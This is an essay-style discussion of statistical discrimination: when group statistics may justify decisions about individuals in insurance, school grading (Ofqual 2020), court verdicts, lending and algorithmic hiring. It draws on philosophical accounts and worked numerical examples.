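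In *Statistical Discrimination*, Lever (2016) gives higher car insurance prices for young drivers as a standard example. A new driver of 18 has no driving record, so the insurer has little besides her age to consider, and it can charge her more while still believing that she can choose to drive carefully. The higher price is harder to justify if the insurer could cheaply record how she brakes and corners but doesn't offer to. People don't choose their age, but young drivers as such are not victims of an earlier injustice, and nearly all of them can expect to pay less later, whereas people charged more because of their postal code may not.

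The smoking example comes from *You Are Not Worth the Risk* (Scholes, 2014). An employer has 12 good candidates for a job and wants to interview five. Two of the candidates smoke, and the employer drops them because it has read that smokers are less productive on average. If it has already compared the candidates' work records and found no reason to prefer any of them, it has used the information available and given weight to what they have done. It could learn more by interviewing all 12, but that would more than double the cost. Smoking is also more a matter of choice than age is, although that doesn't make it good evidence about someone's work. Rejecting smokers would compound an injustice only in special cases, such as when someone took up smoking because of an injustice.

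Scholes nevertheless argues that this kind of screening is a cause for moral concern, because it may be degrading in a way that its use in insurance is not and is likely to limit people's freedom in finding work. The concern about freedom seems stronger when many employers read the same research. A smoker whom one employer rejects can apply to another, but if all employers follow the same rule, a small difference in average productivity could keep an excellent worker out of a whole occupation. An insurer can raise the price a little for a small difference in risk, whereas an employer with one vacancy has to accept or reject each applicant.

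Screening can hurt people even when their group is no worse than average. In another of Scholes's examples, three quarters of a suburb's residents come from well-supported families and are unusually good prospects, while the rest come from gang families and are unusually poor ones. The suburb's average productivity is the same as elsewhere, but a cautious employer may avoid all its residents because hiring one is riskier. Most of the people it rejects would then be better than average.

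### A grade is not a forecast

In 2020 the government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic, so pupils needed grades without exam results. Teachers proposed a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set how many pupils at each school would get each grade. The model started from the school's results in the previous three years and adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams. In large classes, pupils got their grades according to their rank, and the teachers' proposed grades had no direct effect.

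Suppose two schools each have 20 pupils taking mathematics, and the model allows one A at the first school and six at the second. The pupil ranked second at the first school can't get an A, however good she is, while the pupil ranked sixth at the second school gets one. Her teachers may have seen her solve harder problems than the other pupil can, but the rankings compare pupils only with their classmates.

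On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, the model failed to treat pupils like her as individuals if their own work showed more than their rank did. Ofqual had a reason to distrust the teachers' grades, though, because teachers would have given an A or A* to about 38% of A-level entries (the exams that decide university places), compared with about 25% the year before. Correcting for this across the country was sensible, but a school's past results couldn't show which of its current pupils the teachers had overrated. On Eidelson's account, the grades were more clearly wrong, because they let other pupils' results displace evidence of what this pupil had done with her time at school. If her school had poor results because it was badly funded, Hellman could add that the poor funding harmed her twice, first by limiting what she learned and then, through the model, by limiting the grade she could get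 for it.

But these accounts overlook that a grade is supposed to record what somebody has achieved. A lender's score is a forecast, so the default rate of similar borrowers is relevant to it. Earlier pupils' results may likewise help to predict what a pupil would have got in the exam, but they are not part of her achievement. If she had sat the exam and written perfect answers, an examiner who took marks off because pupils from her school rarely do so well would be falsifying the record. This would be true even if the deduction made the marks a better guide to her ability, as it can when a test is unreliable.

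So the model's grades could have been accurate in aggregate and still have been the wrong kind of grade for a certificate. Including a school's past results in a student's grade also causes trouble for people who use grades as evidence. A university that considers both an applicant's grade and her school when predicting her success will unknowingly count the school twice.

In Ofqual's defence, there were no exam results in 2020, so any grade had to be an estimate. The teachers' grades were estimates too, though they were at least judgements about a particular pupil's work. When pupils received their A-level results in August, nearly 40% of the grades were lower than their teachers had proposed. After four days of protests, the government abandoned the model and gave pupils the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's. As forecasts of exam results, the final grades were clearly too high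 on average.

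## Whether a group statistic is evidence about its member

A verdict records what a particular person did, and courts are reluctant to base one on what other people did, even when this would usually give the right answer. Philosophers often discuss this reluctance through a case that L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977. As *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* recounts it, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator, whom later writers call John, knowing only that he was there. A civil court asks whether a claim is more likely true than false, and there is a 50.1% chance that John didn't pay. By that reasoning, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including the 499 against people who had paid.

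*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a version of the case in which only ten of the 1,000 people bought tickets, so John is 99% likely to be a gatecrasher. It still seems wrong to hold him liable on that basis, yet few people would object to using a video recording that was no more reliable.

They make the same comparison with buses. In one case, an eyewitness says that a Blue Bus Company bus caused an accident, and 70% of the buses she identifies this way really are the company's. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will usually find against the company in the first case but not in the second. Yet both kinds of evidence are calibrated, in that each supports a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time.

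The errors can still be distributed very differently. Suppose a court blames the company for every unexplained accident because it owns 70 of every 100 buses. In 100 accidents the court is right 70 times, but it also blames the company for all 30 accidents that other firms' buses caused. Now suppose the company owns half the buses, and a witness to each accident is right 70% of the time about whether the bus was the company's. The witness names the company in 50 of 100 accidents and is right about 35 of them, which is again 70%, but wrongly blames it for only 15 of the 50 accidents that other firms caused. Relying on market share is like using the group-average score, which led the lender to refuse every applicant who would have repaid.

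According to *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* (Adams, 2023), most writers on this problem look for something that would justify the distrust of statistics, and few try to debunk it.

### Evidence with a causal connection

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, thinks people feel that such cases lack a causal connection between the evidence and the act. In her example, Mrs. Smith swerves to avoid a cab weaving across the road at night and hits a parked car. She couldn't see the cab's colour, but Red Cab operated 60% of the cabs in town that night.

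Three kinds of further evidence would provide the connection. A witness might say that the cab looked red, and the cab would have looked red because it was red. Red Cab's party for its drivers that evening might have turned into a drunken brawl, which would help explain the accident. Or a red cab with a drunken driver might have crashed four blocks away soon afterwards, and the driver's drunkenness would explain both crashes. Red Cab's share of the cabs has no such connection with the accident.

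Thomson accepts some statistics as individualised evidence. If the racial makeup of an organisation's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population, this suggests that the organisation intends to discriminate. The figures count as individualised evidence because that intention would explain both them and the organisation's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

Thomson concedes that a causal connection needn't make a claim more probable. She wants one because of what people do when they say they know something. If Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, Alfred can be 95% confident that Bert will lose. But Alfred shouldn't tell Bert that he knows this and encourage him to throw the tickets away, because Alfred has no inside information. Someone who says "I know" invites others to rely on it and should have something close to a guarantee, especially if those others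 could lose a great deal. Thomson thinks jurors do something similar when they declare a defendant guilty, since other people will act on their word.

This explains the discomfort well, but courts don't always insist on such evidence. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points to lawsuits over harmful substances, where courts treat purely statistical evidence as sufficient. Suppose a disease normally affects ten people in 10,000 but affects 25 in 10,000 among workers exposed to a chemical. The chemical then presumably caused 15 of the 25 cases, so each sick worker has a 60% chance of being one of those 15, though there may be no way to tell which workers they are. The chemical's known effects arguably supply a causal connection, but only for the workers in general, since ten of the 25 would have fallen ill anyway.

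In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross defends some verdicts based on statistics alone. If several firms could have caused an injury and no evidence can show which one did, a court that insists on such evidence leaves the victim with nothing, which may also be a serious injustice. This argument is weaker for the rodeo's organisers, because they could have issued tickets and checked them.

### Beliefs that would have been different

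Enoch and colleagues begin with another lottery. If you hold one ticket in a million, you don't know you have lost until you hear the result. Now suppose you hold one ticket in a thousand and your number isn't among the winners in the newspaper. Allowing for misprints, the chance that you have won is again one in a million, but this time most people would say you know you lost. The difference is that the newspaper would probably have printed your number if you had won, whereas the odds in the first lottery would have been one in a million even if you had won.

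A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. A verdict based on a good eyewitness is sensitive, because she would probably have said something else if another company's bus had been involved. A verdict against John is not sensitive, because the attendance figures would have been the same had he been one of the ten who paid, and the court would still have found against him.

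Enoch and colleagues then argue that courts shouldn't care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask which of two criminal justice systems you would choose for your children: one that convicts only on sensitive evidence, or one that doesn't require sensitivity but convicts fewer innocent people. They think preferring the first would be a kind of fetishism. *Accuracy and Statistical Evidence* denies that courts must give up accuracy to treat the two kinds of evidence differently, and argues that a concern for accuracy can itself justify doing so.

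Enoch and colleagues instead offer a reason based on incentives, which they adapt from Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence about a defendant's character. If courts relied on attendance figures, John would have little reason to buy a ticket, since he would lose the case either way. Relying on video would give him a reason to pay. So the law has a practical reason to prefer sensitive evidence, which depends on what people do.

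This argument works better for the rodeo than for the buses. Even if a court relied on market share, the Blue Bus Company's drivers would have a reason to be careful, because fewer accidents would mean fewer claims. The smaller firms would have less reason to be careful. The argument also gives no reason to reject statistics where nobody's behaviour will change, yet the verdict against John seems just as wrong if this is the last rodeo ever held.

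### Possible exceptions and moral stakes

The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that when we form beliefs about a person, we should often consider that they may be an exception to a generalisation. A court can't use the attendance figures to rule this out for John, because the figures imply that ten people are exceptions. But it can normally disregard the possibility that an eyewitness made a mistake, unless something suggests that she did.

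But it is unclear why a court may disregard that possibility if it knows that 30% of her identifications are wrong. Enoch and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Martin Smith, suggest that we would expect an explanation if the witness turned out to be wrong, such as bad light or a lie, but there would be nothing to explain if John turned out to have paid. This seems true, though a later explanation doesn't help the person harmed by the mistake.

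A lender can also keep exceptions in mind and still refuse people. A score of 42.5% already implies that more than half of those who receive it will repay. This may not satisfy Moss, who thinks that even a belief about probability can fall short of knowledge if it neglects relevant exceptions. But a lender who considers at length whether an applicant is among the 230 who will repay still ends up with 42.5%.

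Rima Basu and others argue that we need more evidence for a belief if it could wrong someone. In a common example, the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his Washington club in 1995 when a woman gave him her coat-check ticket and told him to fetch her coat. On this view, even if nearly all the Black men at the club were staff, she needed better evidence before believing that he was, because the mistake was demeaning in a society that has long put Black people in subordinate roles. In medicine, *The credence of statistical generalisations should not categorically license outright rational belief* (Ganya, 2024) also uses a moral argument against moving directly from a statistic about a demographic group to a belief.

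Critics reply that this confuses belief with action. The woman could have thought Franklin was probably an attendant and asked him politely, or looked for someone in uniform. The high stakes gave her a reason to act carefully, but it isn't obvious that they changed what her evidence supported. Basu thinks a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it, and many people would be hurt to learn that a friend had privately assumed such a thing about them.

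Moral stakes don't explain the gatecrasher case very well. John may stand to lose little more than the price of a ticket. And if high stakes only raised the probability that a court requires, a high enough share of gatecrashers would always meet the requirement. But a case in which only one of a million spectators paid seems no easier than the original.

### Charles Shonubi's seven earlier trips

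In one American drug case, a court tried to use such statistics. Charles Shonubi flew from Nigeria to New York in December 1991 with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. The courts disagreed about his sentence (Newman, 1997, *United States v. O Shonubi*). A jury convicted him of importing 427.4 grams, which meant 78 to 97 months in prison. But the trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier smuggling trips, and federal guidelines required a sentence based on the total. Nobody knew how much he had carried on those trips, so Weinstein multiplied 427.4 grams by eight and imposed 151 months.

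The appeal court overturned this sentence in 1993 and demanded "specific evidence" of the quantity, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony. Weinstein then obtained records of 117 other Nigerian heroin swallowers arrested at the same airport during the same period, and heard from several statisticians.

| Basis of the estimate | Total for eight trips |
|---|---|
| Shonubi's last trip, multiplied by eight | 3,419 g |
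| His last trip plus seven loads drawn at random from the 117 smugglers | 75% chance of more than 3,140 g |
| Loads that rise steadily from the smallest among the 117 to his last | 1,930 g |
| The same, but with slower learning | 1,479 g |
| Weinstein's own model, under three standards of proof | 752 g, 1,964 g or 2,110 g |
| The last trip only | 427 g |

Weinstein settled on a total between 1,000 and 3,000 grams. With an increase for lying at the trial, this led to the same 151-month sentence. Newman's court overturned the sentence again because the records showed what 117 other people had done, not what Shonubi had done. Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Shonubi* (1997) reports that Weinstein then reduced the sentence.

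Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson defended Newman's decision in 2001, partly because of the reference class problem. Shonubi belonged to many groups besides Nigerian heroin swallowers. He was a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, for instance, and other toll collectors presumably smuggled nothing. They also thought the statistics had too little to do with Shonubi's own agency. They titled their article "Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?" Enoch and colleagues answer that a court punishes people for the crime, whatever evidence it uses to prove it.

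The toll collectors are not a serious alternative as a reference class, since Weinstein had already found that Shonubi went to Nigeria for heroin. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* proposes choosing between classes with the methods statisticians use to choose between models, which would presumably reject the toll collectors too. Choosing between all smugglers and beginners is harder, because the records don't show how many trips each of the 117 smugglers had made. All 117 had also been caught, so if customs officers catch people with large loads more often, the records overstate what Shonubi carried on the seven trips when he got through.

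Newman's distinction between Shonubi's conduct and other people's doesn't fully explain the two rulings. The appeal court also rejected the first estimate, which used only Shonubi's own last trip. Yet it accepted the figure of 427.4 grams, which a chemist had estimated from four of the 103 balloons. Newman notes that the defence hadn't objected to that estimate, and that it concerned the crime the jury had convicted Shonubi of. The second reason seems better. Leaving out the seven earlier trips treats Shonubi as if he had carried nothing on them, which is hard to believe, but he had never been charged for them.

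### From verdicts to forecasts

A court that finds against John declares that he broke the rules. A lender can refuse an applicant with a 42.5% risk of default without believing that she will default. By its own estimate she will probably repay, but it refuses her because one default costs as much as it earns from nine repayments. The refusal is more like Alfred betting against Bert's tickets than claiming to know that Bert will lose. Enoch and colleagues likewise accept that a deli's poor record can be a good reason to avoid its sandwiches. A court also presumes at the outset that John isn't liable, and there is no similar presumption that a loan applicant will repay.

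*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) distinguishes diagnostic evidence, such as a fingerprint or an eyewitness's memory, from predictive evidence, such as a profile of likely offenders. A default that hasn't happened yet can't have left any traces, so a forecast of one has to rely on predictive evidence. If only diagnostic evidence counted as evidence about an individual, no forecast could be about an individual.

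The objection to bare statistics is harder to dismiss when a forecast affects punishment. American judges may consult the COMPAS risk tool at sentencing, within limits that the Wisconsin Supreme Court set in State v. Loomis. Sabera argues in *Beyond "Fairness"* that making such tools fairer between groups isn't enough, because punishing people on a prediction violates their right to be treated as individuals.

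Sabera takes this right from Jorgensen's *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021), which describes it as a claim to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. On Jorgensen's view, the state may use statistical predictions, but people must be able to anticipate which facts will count against them and act to avoid suspicion. Jorgensen also holds that the state shouldn't treat unchosen traits, or signs that someone has suffered from an unjust distribution, as evidence of lawbreaking. Otherwise, law-abiding people who share such a trait would bear more suspicion than others and could do nothing about it. A private lender doesn't administer the law, so extending this view to loans would need a further argument, perhaps that people can't live a normal life without credit.

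On Thomson's account, a borrower's own payment record is usually individual evidence. Careful habits or a steady income would explain both her past payments and her future ones, just as drunkenness explained both of the driver's crashes. But a low income also counts, because it can cause a default. Even a postal code might count, if the district's main employer is about to close. Thomson's test therefore doesn't separate facts about a person from facts about her neighbourhood in the way a refused borrower would probably want.

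Whether the record is sensitive depends on why people default. If the cause is carelessness, a borrower who was going to repay would probably have had a better record. If the cause is an illness next year, her record would have been the same. Across the district, the finer score approves 570 of the 800 people who would repay, or 71%, so it usually responds to the difference between repaying and defaulting, whereas the group-average score never does. This doesn't help the other 230 who would repay, because their records don't distinguish them from the 170 who would default. A good record also doesn't meet Moss's demand to rule out exceptions, since 30 of the 600 safer applicants will default.

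Using payment records is easiest to justify on views about incentives and avoidability. A borrower who knows that lenders will check her record has a reason to pay on time, and she can usually do something to improve it, whereas she can change her postal code only by moving. This advantage depends on her having had a chance to build a record, and people whom lenders have always refused may never get that chance.

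## Weighing the cost to the exception against the gain to everyone else

Refusing a loan can be reasonable on the evidence and still deprive a reliable borrower of a home or a business. Whether she should bear that loss depends partly on who gains from the lending rule and how much.

### What better information is worth, and to whom

Lending to all 1,000 applicants in the district would lose the lender 100 loan values, refusing them all would earn nothing, and using the finer score to decide would earn 30. The lender will therefore pay at most 30 loan values for the income and credit checks.

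This limit leaves out what the 570 reliable borrowers gain. Suppose a loan is worth 20% of its value to each of them, after everything they pay for it. Together they gain 114. If the checks cost 50, the lender does better to refuse everyone, although buying the checks would leave the lender and these borrowers 94 better off between them. (The 30 who default may be worse off for having borrowed.)

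In the neighbouring district, the lender makes 20 by lending to everyone and 46 by using the finer score, so it would pay up to 26 for the same checks there. That is almost as much as it would pay in the original district, even though the checks give 600 people access to credit in the original district and only remove access in the neighbouring one.

Competition can also discourage a lender from finding out who is reliable. Suppose it offers the 400 riskier applicants trial loans of a tenth of the usual size, and the same 230 people repay. The trial loses 13, but the lender can then earn 23 on full-sized loans to the 230. If a rival sees the repayments in their credit files, however, it can offer them a better price without having paid for the trial. (The trial would also be less useful if people repay small loans in order to get large ones, or default because of later bad luck.)

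Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe a similar problem among people who choose one after another. Nobody buys a car that is probably worse just to inform future customers, so if a good option has an unlucky start, people may stop choosing it and never discover their mistake. A district where the first few borrowers happen to default could lose access to credit in the same way.

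### One price or two

So far the lender has charged a margin of 10% and refused anyone for whom this was too little. It could instead lend to everyone at a higher margin. To cover the 180 loan values lost on 200 defaults, it would need a margin of 180/800, or 22.5%, from each of the 800 people who repay. With the finer score, it could charge each group its own break-even price, assuming the same people borrow and default whatever the price.

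| | One price | Separate prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price for the safer 600 | 22.5% | 4.7% |
| Paid by the 570 of them who repay | 128.25 | 27 |
| Price for the riskier 400 | 22.5% | 66.5% |
| Paid by the 230 of them who repay | 51.75 | 153 |
| Total, in loan values | 180 | 180 |

Moving to separate prices saves the 570 reliable borrowers a total of 101.25 loan values and costs the 230, who are also reliable, the same amount. By contrast, when the alternative was refusing everybody, the finer score let the 570 borrow without taking anything from the 230.

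Insurers call a price actuarially fair if it equals the customer's expected cost. By this standard, the separate prices of 4.7% and 66.5% are fair, and the single price makes safe borrowers subsidise risky ones. Others think people should share risks, especially risks they can't help. But borrowers share risk under separate prices too. Each of the 230 who repay pays 66.5% because the lender can't distinguish her from the 170 who default. The two sides therefore disagree about how widely to share a risk, and actuarially fair pricing spreads it across smaller groups as the data improve.

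A single price is hard to maintain in a competitive market. A rival with the finer score can offer the 600 a price of 10%, leaving the first lender with the riskier 400. Safe borrowers may also decide not to borrow. If half of the 600 stay away, the break-even price for everyone else rises to 32.3%, which may drive away more safe borrowers. Sharing the risk across the whole district therefore probably requires a rule that binds every lender. Separate prices would amount to a refusal for many of the 400, because few people can afford a margin of 66.5%. Trying to pay it may also cause some of them to default.

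### What people find fair in insurance

Barry and Charpentier (2022), in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, note that insurers faced disputes about fairness early in their history. More detailed data have produced odd new cases. Van Bekkum (2026), in *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a Dutch driver could pay up to €200 a year more than a next-door neighbour of the same age and gender with the same car. Van Bekkum, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Heskes (2024), in *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation*, use the term "unfair differentiation" for practices that seem unfair but don't harm a group protected by discrimination law.

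In *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025) surveyed 999 Dutch adults from an online panel. Respondents read short descriptions of insurance practices and rated their agreement with "I think this practice is fair" from 1 to 5. Of the facts an insurer might use to set a car premium, only the customer's driving behavior, as recorded by a tracker in the car, and the car's top speed scored above the midpoint of 3. Postal code, age and house number all scored below it.

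People who thought customers could influence their premiums also tended to find the practices fairer, and differences in perceived influence accounted for 54% of the variation in fairness ratings. Differences in how logical the practices seemed accounted for 84%. But calling a way of setting premiums "logical" is close to calling it fair, so the second result may partly measure the same opinion twice.

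These answers support Alice's complaint about her deposit, but they don't amount to support for actuarial fairness. One question described an insurer that charges more for burglary insurance in neighbourhoods with more burglaries, so poorer people pay more on average. Respondents rated this practice about 1.8 for fairness on average, even though the price followed the risk. They might object to the district's separate prices for the same reason, since income is one of the two facts that distinguish the 600 from the 400.

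The sample was not fully representative, and the questions described who would pay more under a practice but not who would pay more if the insurer gave it up. A safe driver who dislikes pricing by postal code might like it better after learning that the alternative would raise her premium. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues also warn that people may buy a cheap policy even if they consider that kind of policy unfair.

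### Total welfare, prospects and complaints

One way to judge these policies is to add up everyone's gains and losses. If a loan is worth 20% of its value to each of the 230, lending to them brings them 46 in total. But the lender must approve all 400 to reach them, which costs it 130. Total welfare is then higher if the lender refuses everyone, unless the 170 who default benefit enough from money they never pay back. If we leave the 170 out, a loan would have to be worth about 57% of its value to each of the 230 for lending to break even. A loan for a new car probably wouldn't be worth that much to the borrower, but a loan that prevents an eviction might be.

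Adding up everyone's gains and losses also favours the finer score over the group-average score whenever the total gain exceeds the cost of the checks. It is less useful for choosing between one price and two. If everybody borrows either way, the same 180 changes hands, and the total differs only if money matters more to some people than to others. The 400 are probably poorer, which favours a single price, but the total gets worse if that price drives safe borrowers away.

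Another approach is to consider an applicant who knows only that she is one of the 1,000. With separate prices, she has a 57% chance of repaying at 4.7% and a 23% chance of repaying at 66.5%, so she should expect to pay 18% of a loan. With a single price, she has an 80% chance of paying 22.5%, so her expected payment is also 18%. If she dislikes risk, she should prefer the single price, because it insures her against turning out to be in the riskier group.

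An applicant who knows her own income and credit history has no reason to want this insurance. If she is one of the 600, separate prices lower her expected payment from about 21% of the loan to 4.5%. The argument from prospects therefore depends on what we assume people know when they choose, which is another form of the reference class problem. The argument favours sharing if they know only their district, but separate prices if they know everything in the lender's files.

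Other theories judge a rule by the complaints that individuals could make afterwards. Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, for instance, a rule is acceptable only if no one could reasonably reject it. Each of the 570 can complain of paying about 18 percentage points more under a single price than under separate prices, while each of the 230 can complain of paying 44 points more under separate prices. If only the largest individual complaint matters, the single price is preferable, however many people make the smaller one. A defender of actuarial fairness would reply that losing a subsidy is no ground for complaint, so we can't compare the complaints without first deciding what each person was entitled to.

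A low-risk applicant can reasonably reject a rule that refuses her whole district if checking her file costs less than 3% of a loan, because hardly anyone gains from the cruder rule. If the check costs 5%, the lender has a reason not to pay for it, but she might gladly pay herself, since the loan is worth 20% to her. A rule that stops her from doing so is hard to justify. She could more reasonably accept a rule that judges the district by its average but lets any resident submit evidence at a modest cost.

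The 230 have no such evidence. Beforehand, each can say only that she has a 57.5% chance of repaying, like everyone else among the 400. A rule that refuses people at this risk might be reasonable to accept if everyone is sometimes in the riskier group and benefits from cheaper credit the rest of the time. Someone who is in the riskier group every year gets little in return.

A lottery could spread out the refusals. The philosopher John Broome, whom Hedden and Raghavan discuss, holds that people with equal claims to something that can't be divided should have equal chances of getting it. He also thinks people with slightly weaker claims should still have some chance. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this and suggest that fairness may only require giving the good to those with the strongest claims. In lending, the cost of a lottery depends on the applicants' risk of default. At an 11% risk, this lender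 loses only 1% of a loan's value on average, so a lottery just above the threshold would be cheap. At a 42.5% risk, the average loss is 32.5%.

### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, propose that nobody should presume a statistical rule fits the person in front of them, even if the rule is very accurate on average. A decision-maker may use it to harm someone only after taking enough care to exclude the possibility that this person is an exception. How much care is enough depends on three factors:

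- **Individualisation:** how much relevant information about the person the rule uses.
- **Uncertainty:** how much remains unknown, whether because information is missing or because the outcome is partly a matter of chance.
- **Harm:** how badly the decision could hurt the person.

The more a decision could harm someone, the more individualised and certain the prediction behind it must be. Cen and Raghavan imagine a court that must decide at a baby's birth whether to confine the baby for life because it might one day commit murder. Even a prediction that used every available fact would leave too much unknown to justify confinement. Someone challenging a decision doesn't have to show that the prediction was wrong. For example, a defendant jailed before trial can't prove that they would have come to court, but they can object that the judge wasn't entitled to be so sure they wouldn't.

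Because the proposal counts chance as a reason for caution, it gives the 230 something that a demand for more information doesn't. But "exception", like "low-risk", has two senses. If it means someone whose risk is low on fuller information, a lender can look for exceptions by checking more facts. If it means someone who would repay, most applicants with a risk of 42.5% are exceptions, and no lender could be confident that a given applicant isn't one. Cen and Raghavan weigh uncertainty against harm, so that not every refusal is a violation. They leave open how to measure harm, however, and whether a refusal is a violation depends heavily on that judgement.

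The harm from a deposit like Alice's is usually small. She has to hand over €900 more than other customers, presumably for a limited time. A 5% risk could justify this, provided the company considers her payment record if she offers it. The same deposit is a much heavier burden for someone without savings, who may be unable to get electricity from this company.

A refused loan can do more harm. A lender that uses only the district's base rate when it could easily check credit histories fails on individualisation. If it uses the finer score, the dispute is about the remaining uncertainty. Cen and Raghavan suggest a three-stage procedure for contesting decisions, modelled on American employment law. The applicant first argues that the lender gave too little weight to one of the factors. The lender can answer that a different decision would require significant resources or harm others disproportionately.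 Here it could point to the loss of 130 on the 400. The applicant can then propose a better alternative, such as a small trial loan, which might qualify because it would cost the lender a tenth as much.

Detention is much harder to justify than refusing a loan. Suppose a court's risk tool gives 400 defendants a 42.5% risk of missing their hearings. Jailing all of them would prevent 170 missed hearings, but it would also lock up 230 people who would have come. Refusing 230 reliable borrowers can be defensible at that risk because lending to the whole group costs other people a lot of money. Jailing 230 people to avoid those missed hearings is difficult to defend, particularly if the court could remind or supervise the defendants instead.

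### What a human reviewer can add

Cen and Raghavan see an advantage in human judgement because a judge can consider an unexpected fact, such as a defendant's dependents, while most models have fixed inputs. But reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer interviews the 400 refused applicants and correctly classifies 70% of those who would repay and 70% of those who would default. The lender then approves 161 borrowers who repay and 51 who default, and loses about 30 loan values before paying the reviewer. The lender breaks even only if the reviewer correctly classifies about 87% of each group. At 90%, the lender gains 5.4 loan values, so it can spend at most 1.35% of a loan on each interview without losing money.

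The same reviewer could be well worth having in the detention case. At 70% accuracy, the reviewer cuts the number of people jailed needlessly from 230 to 69 but leads to 51 missed hearings. A fallible review is easier to justify when a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong approval.

Reviewers may also repeatedly misjudge the same people. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with non-native accents. An interview could therefore help the applicants who make a good impression more than the ones who would repay. A review based on particular new evidence, such as a year of rent payments, costs less than one based on somebody's general opinion and seems less prone to this problem.

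### When many lenders use the same model

A borrower whom one lender misjudges can normally try another. Hedden and Raghavan credit Kathleen Creel and several co-authors, including Deborah Hellman, with the most prominent objection to what they call algorithmic monoculture. The objection is that if every firm uses the same algorithm, someone it misjudges may be shut out everywhere. Creel and Hellman think this is a problem even when the people shut out don't belong to any recognisable group, so their objection is especially relevant to exceptions. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes a shared model as a bottleneck that a person must pass through to reach many different opportunities.

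Suppose the district has three lenders. If they all use the finer score, all three refuse the same 230 reliable applicants. Suppose instead that each lender still refuses 28.75% of reliable applicants, but their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three refuse the same reliable applicant is then 0.2875³, or 2.4%, so about 19 of the 800 fail to get a loan.

But people who will default also get three chances. If each lender approves 15% of them, 77 of the 200 will get a loan instead of 30. The lenders' combined profit falls from 30 to about 9, so they may become stricter. Real lenders also tend to make the same mistakes, because most of them look at similar facts.

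*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures the problem by dividing the share of people whom every model fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For the 800 reliable applicants and three lenders using the same score, this ratio is 28.75% divided by 2.4%, or about 12. A ratio of 1 would mean no more repeated failure than chance produces.

The experiments used German credit records and American census data, among others. They compared models trained for different prediction tasks on the same people's records with models trained on separate samples. Sharing the records generally made the models fail the same individuals more often, although overall error rates were nearly identical. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for group differences could miss it. Adapting one large pretrained model to several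 tasks gave mixed results, and for images, models trained from scratch failed the same people most. These failures were wrong predictions on different questions, such as whether someone has a job and whether they have health insurance, so they are only indirect evidence about repeated loan refusals.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence from hiring. It analyzes records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the screening company pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and models trained on the play of current employees decide whom to recommend. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, which usually means rejection. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were turned down for all ten. If every position had rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, this would have happened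 to about one person in 6,000. That comparison exaggerates the effect because some positions are stricter than others, but Bommasani and colleagues also find more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

The company stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for any application in the next 330 days, so a single bad result can affect several applications. In a simulation in which everyone applied for every position, every applicant was recommended by at least one model. But applicants would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The study didn't test whether the games predict performance at work, so it shows repeated rejection but not how many of the people rejected would have done the job well.

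Hedden and Raghavan answer the objection by pointing out that the number of jobs limits how many people can have one. If there are 100 candidates and 90 vacancies, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) shows in a theoretical model that more applicants get their first choice when firms share an algorithm, though some may be worse off.

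This reply is less convincing for loans, since a lender can usually approve everyone below its risk threshold. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if thresholds are fixed, separate algorithms will accept more people. They object that this would mean separate algorithms create more jobs, which they consider unrealistic. But in lending, approving one more applicant needn't mean refusing another, so separate models could leave fewer people without credit.

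Separate models can also bring more information into a market. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that a shared algorithm can make firms' decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate for each firm on its own. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a shared algorithm could combine the information from all the separate ones. In their simulations of hiring, averaging the firms' independent estimates gave the best results, separate estimates came close behind, and a single shared estimate did worst. They acknowledge that collecting all the information in one place may cost too much.

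Such a pooled score would help some of the 230, but every lender would refuse the people it still misjudged. Creel would have firms add some randomness to their decisions. She argues on contractualist grounds that people who are shut out everywhere could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative would reduce their number. Randomness is such an alternative near the threshold, but not at a risk of 42.5%, where small trial loans or a review of new evidence look more promising.

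Shared scores also affect how much care lenders owe under Cen and Raghavan's right, because a refusal does more harm when every other lender will repeat it. The borrower then loses all access to credit and the chance to build a record showing she is reliable. Correcting the shared score would restore her access to every lender at once. But if she needs only one loan, the correction is worth no more to ten lenders together than to one, so lenders have little reason to pay for it.

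## What the law gives the low-risk member of a high-risk group

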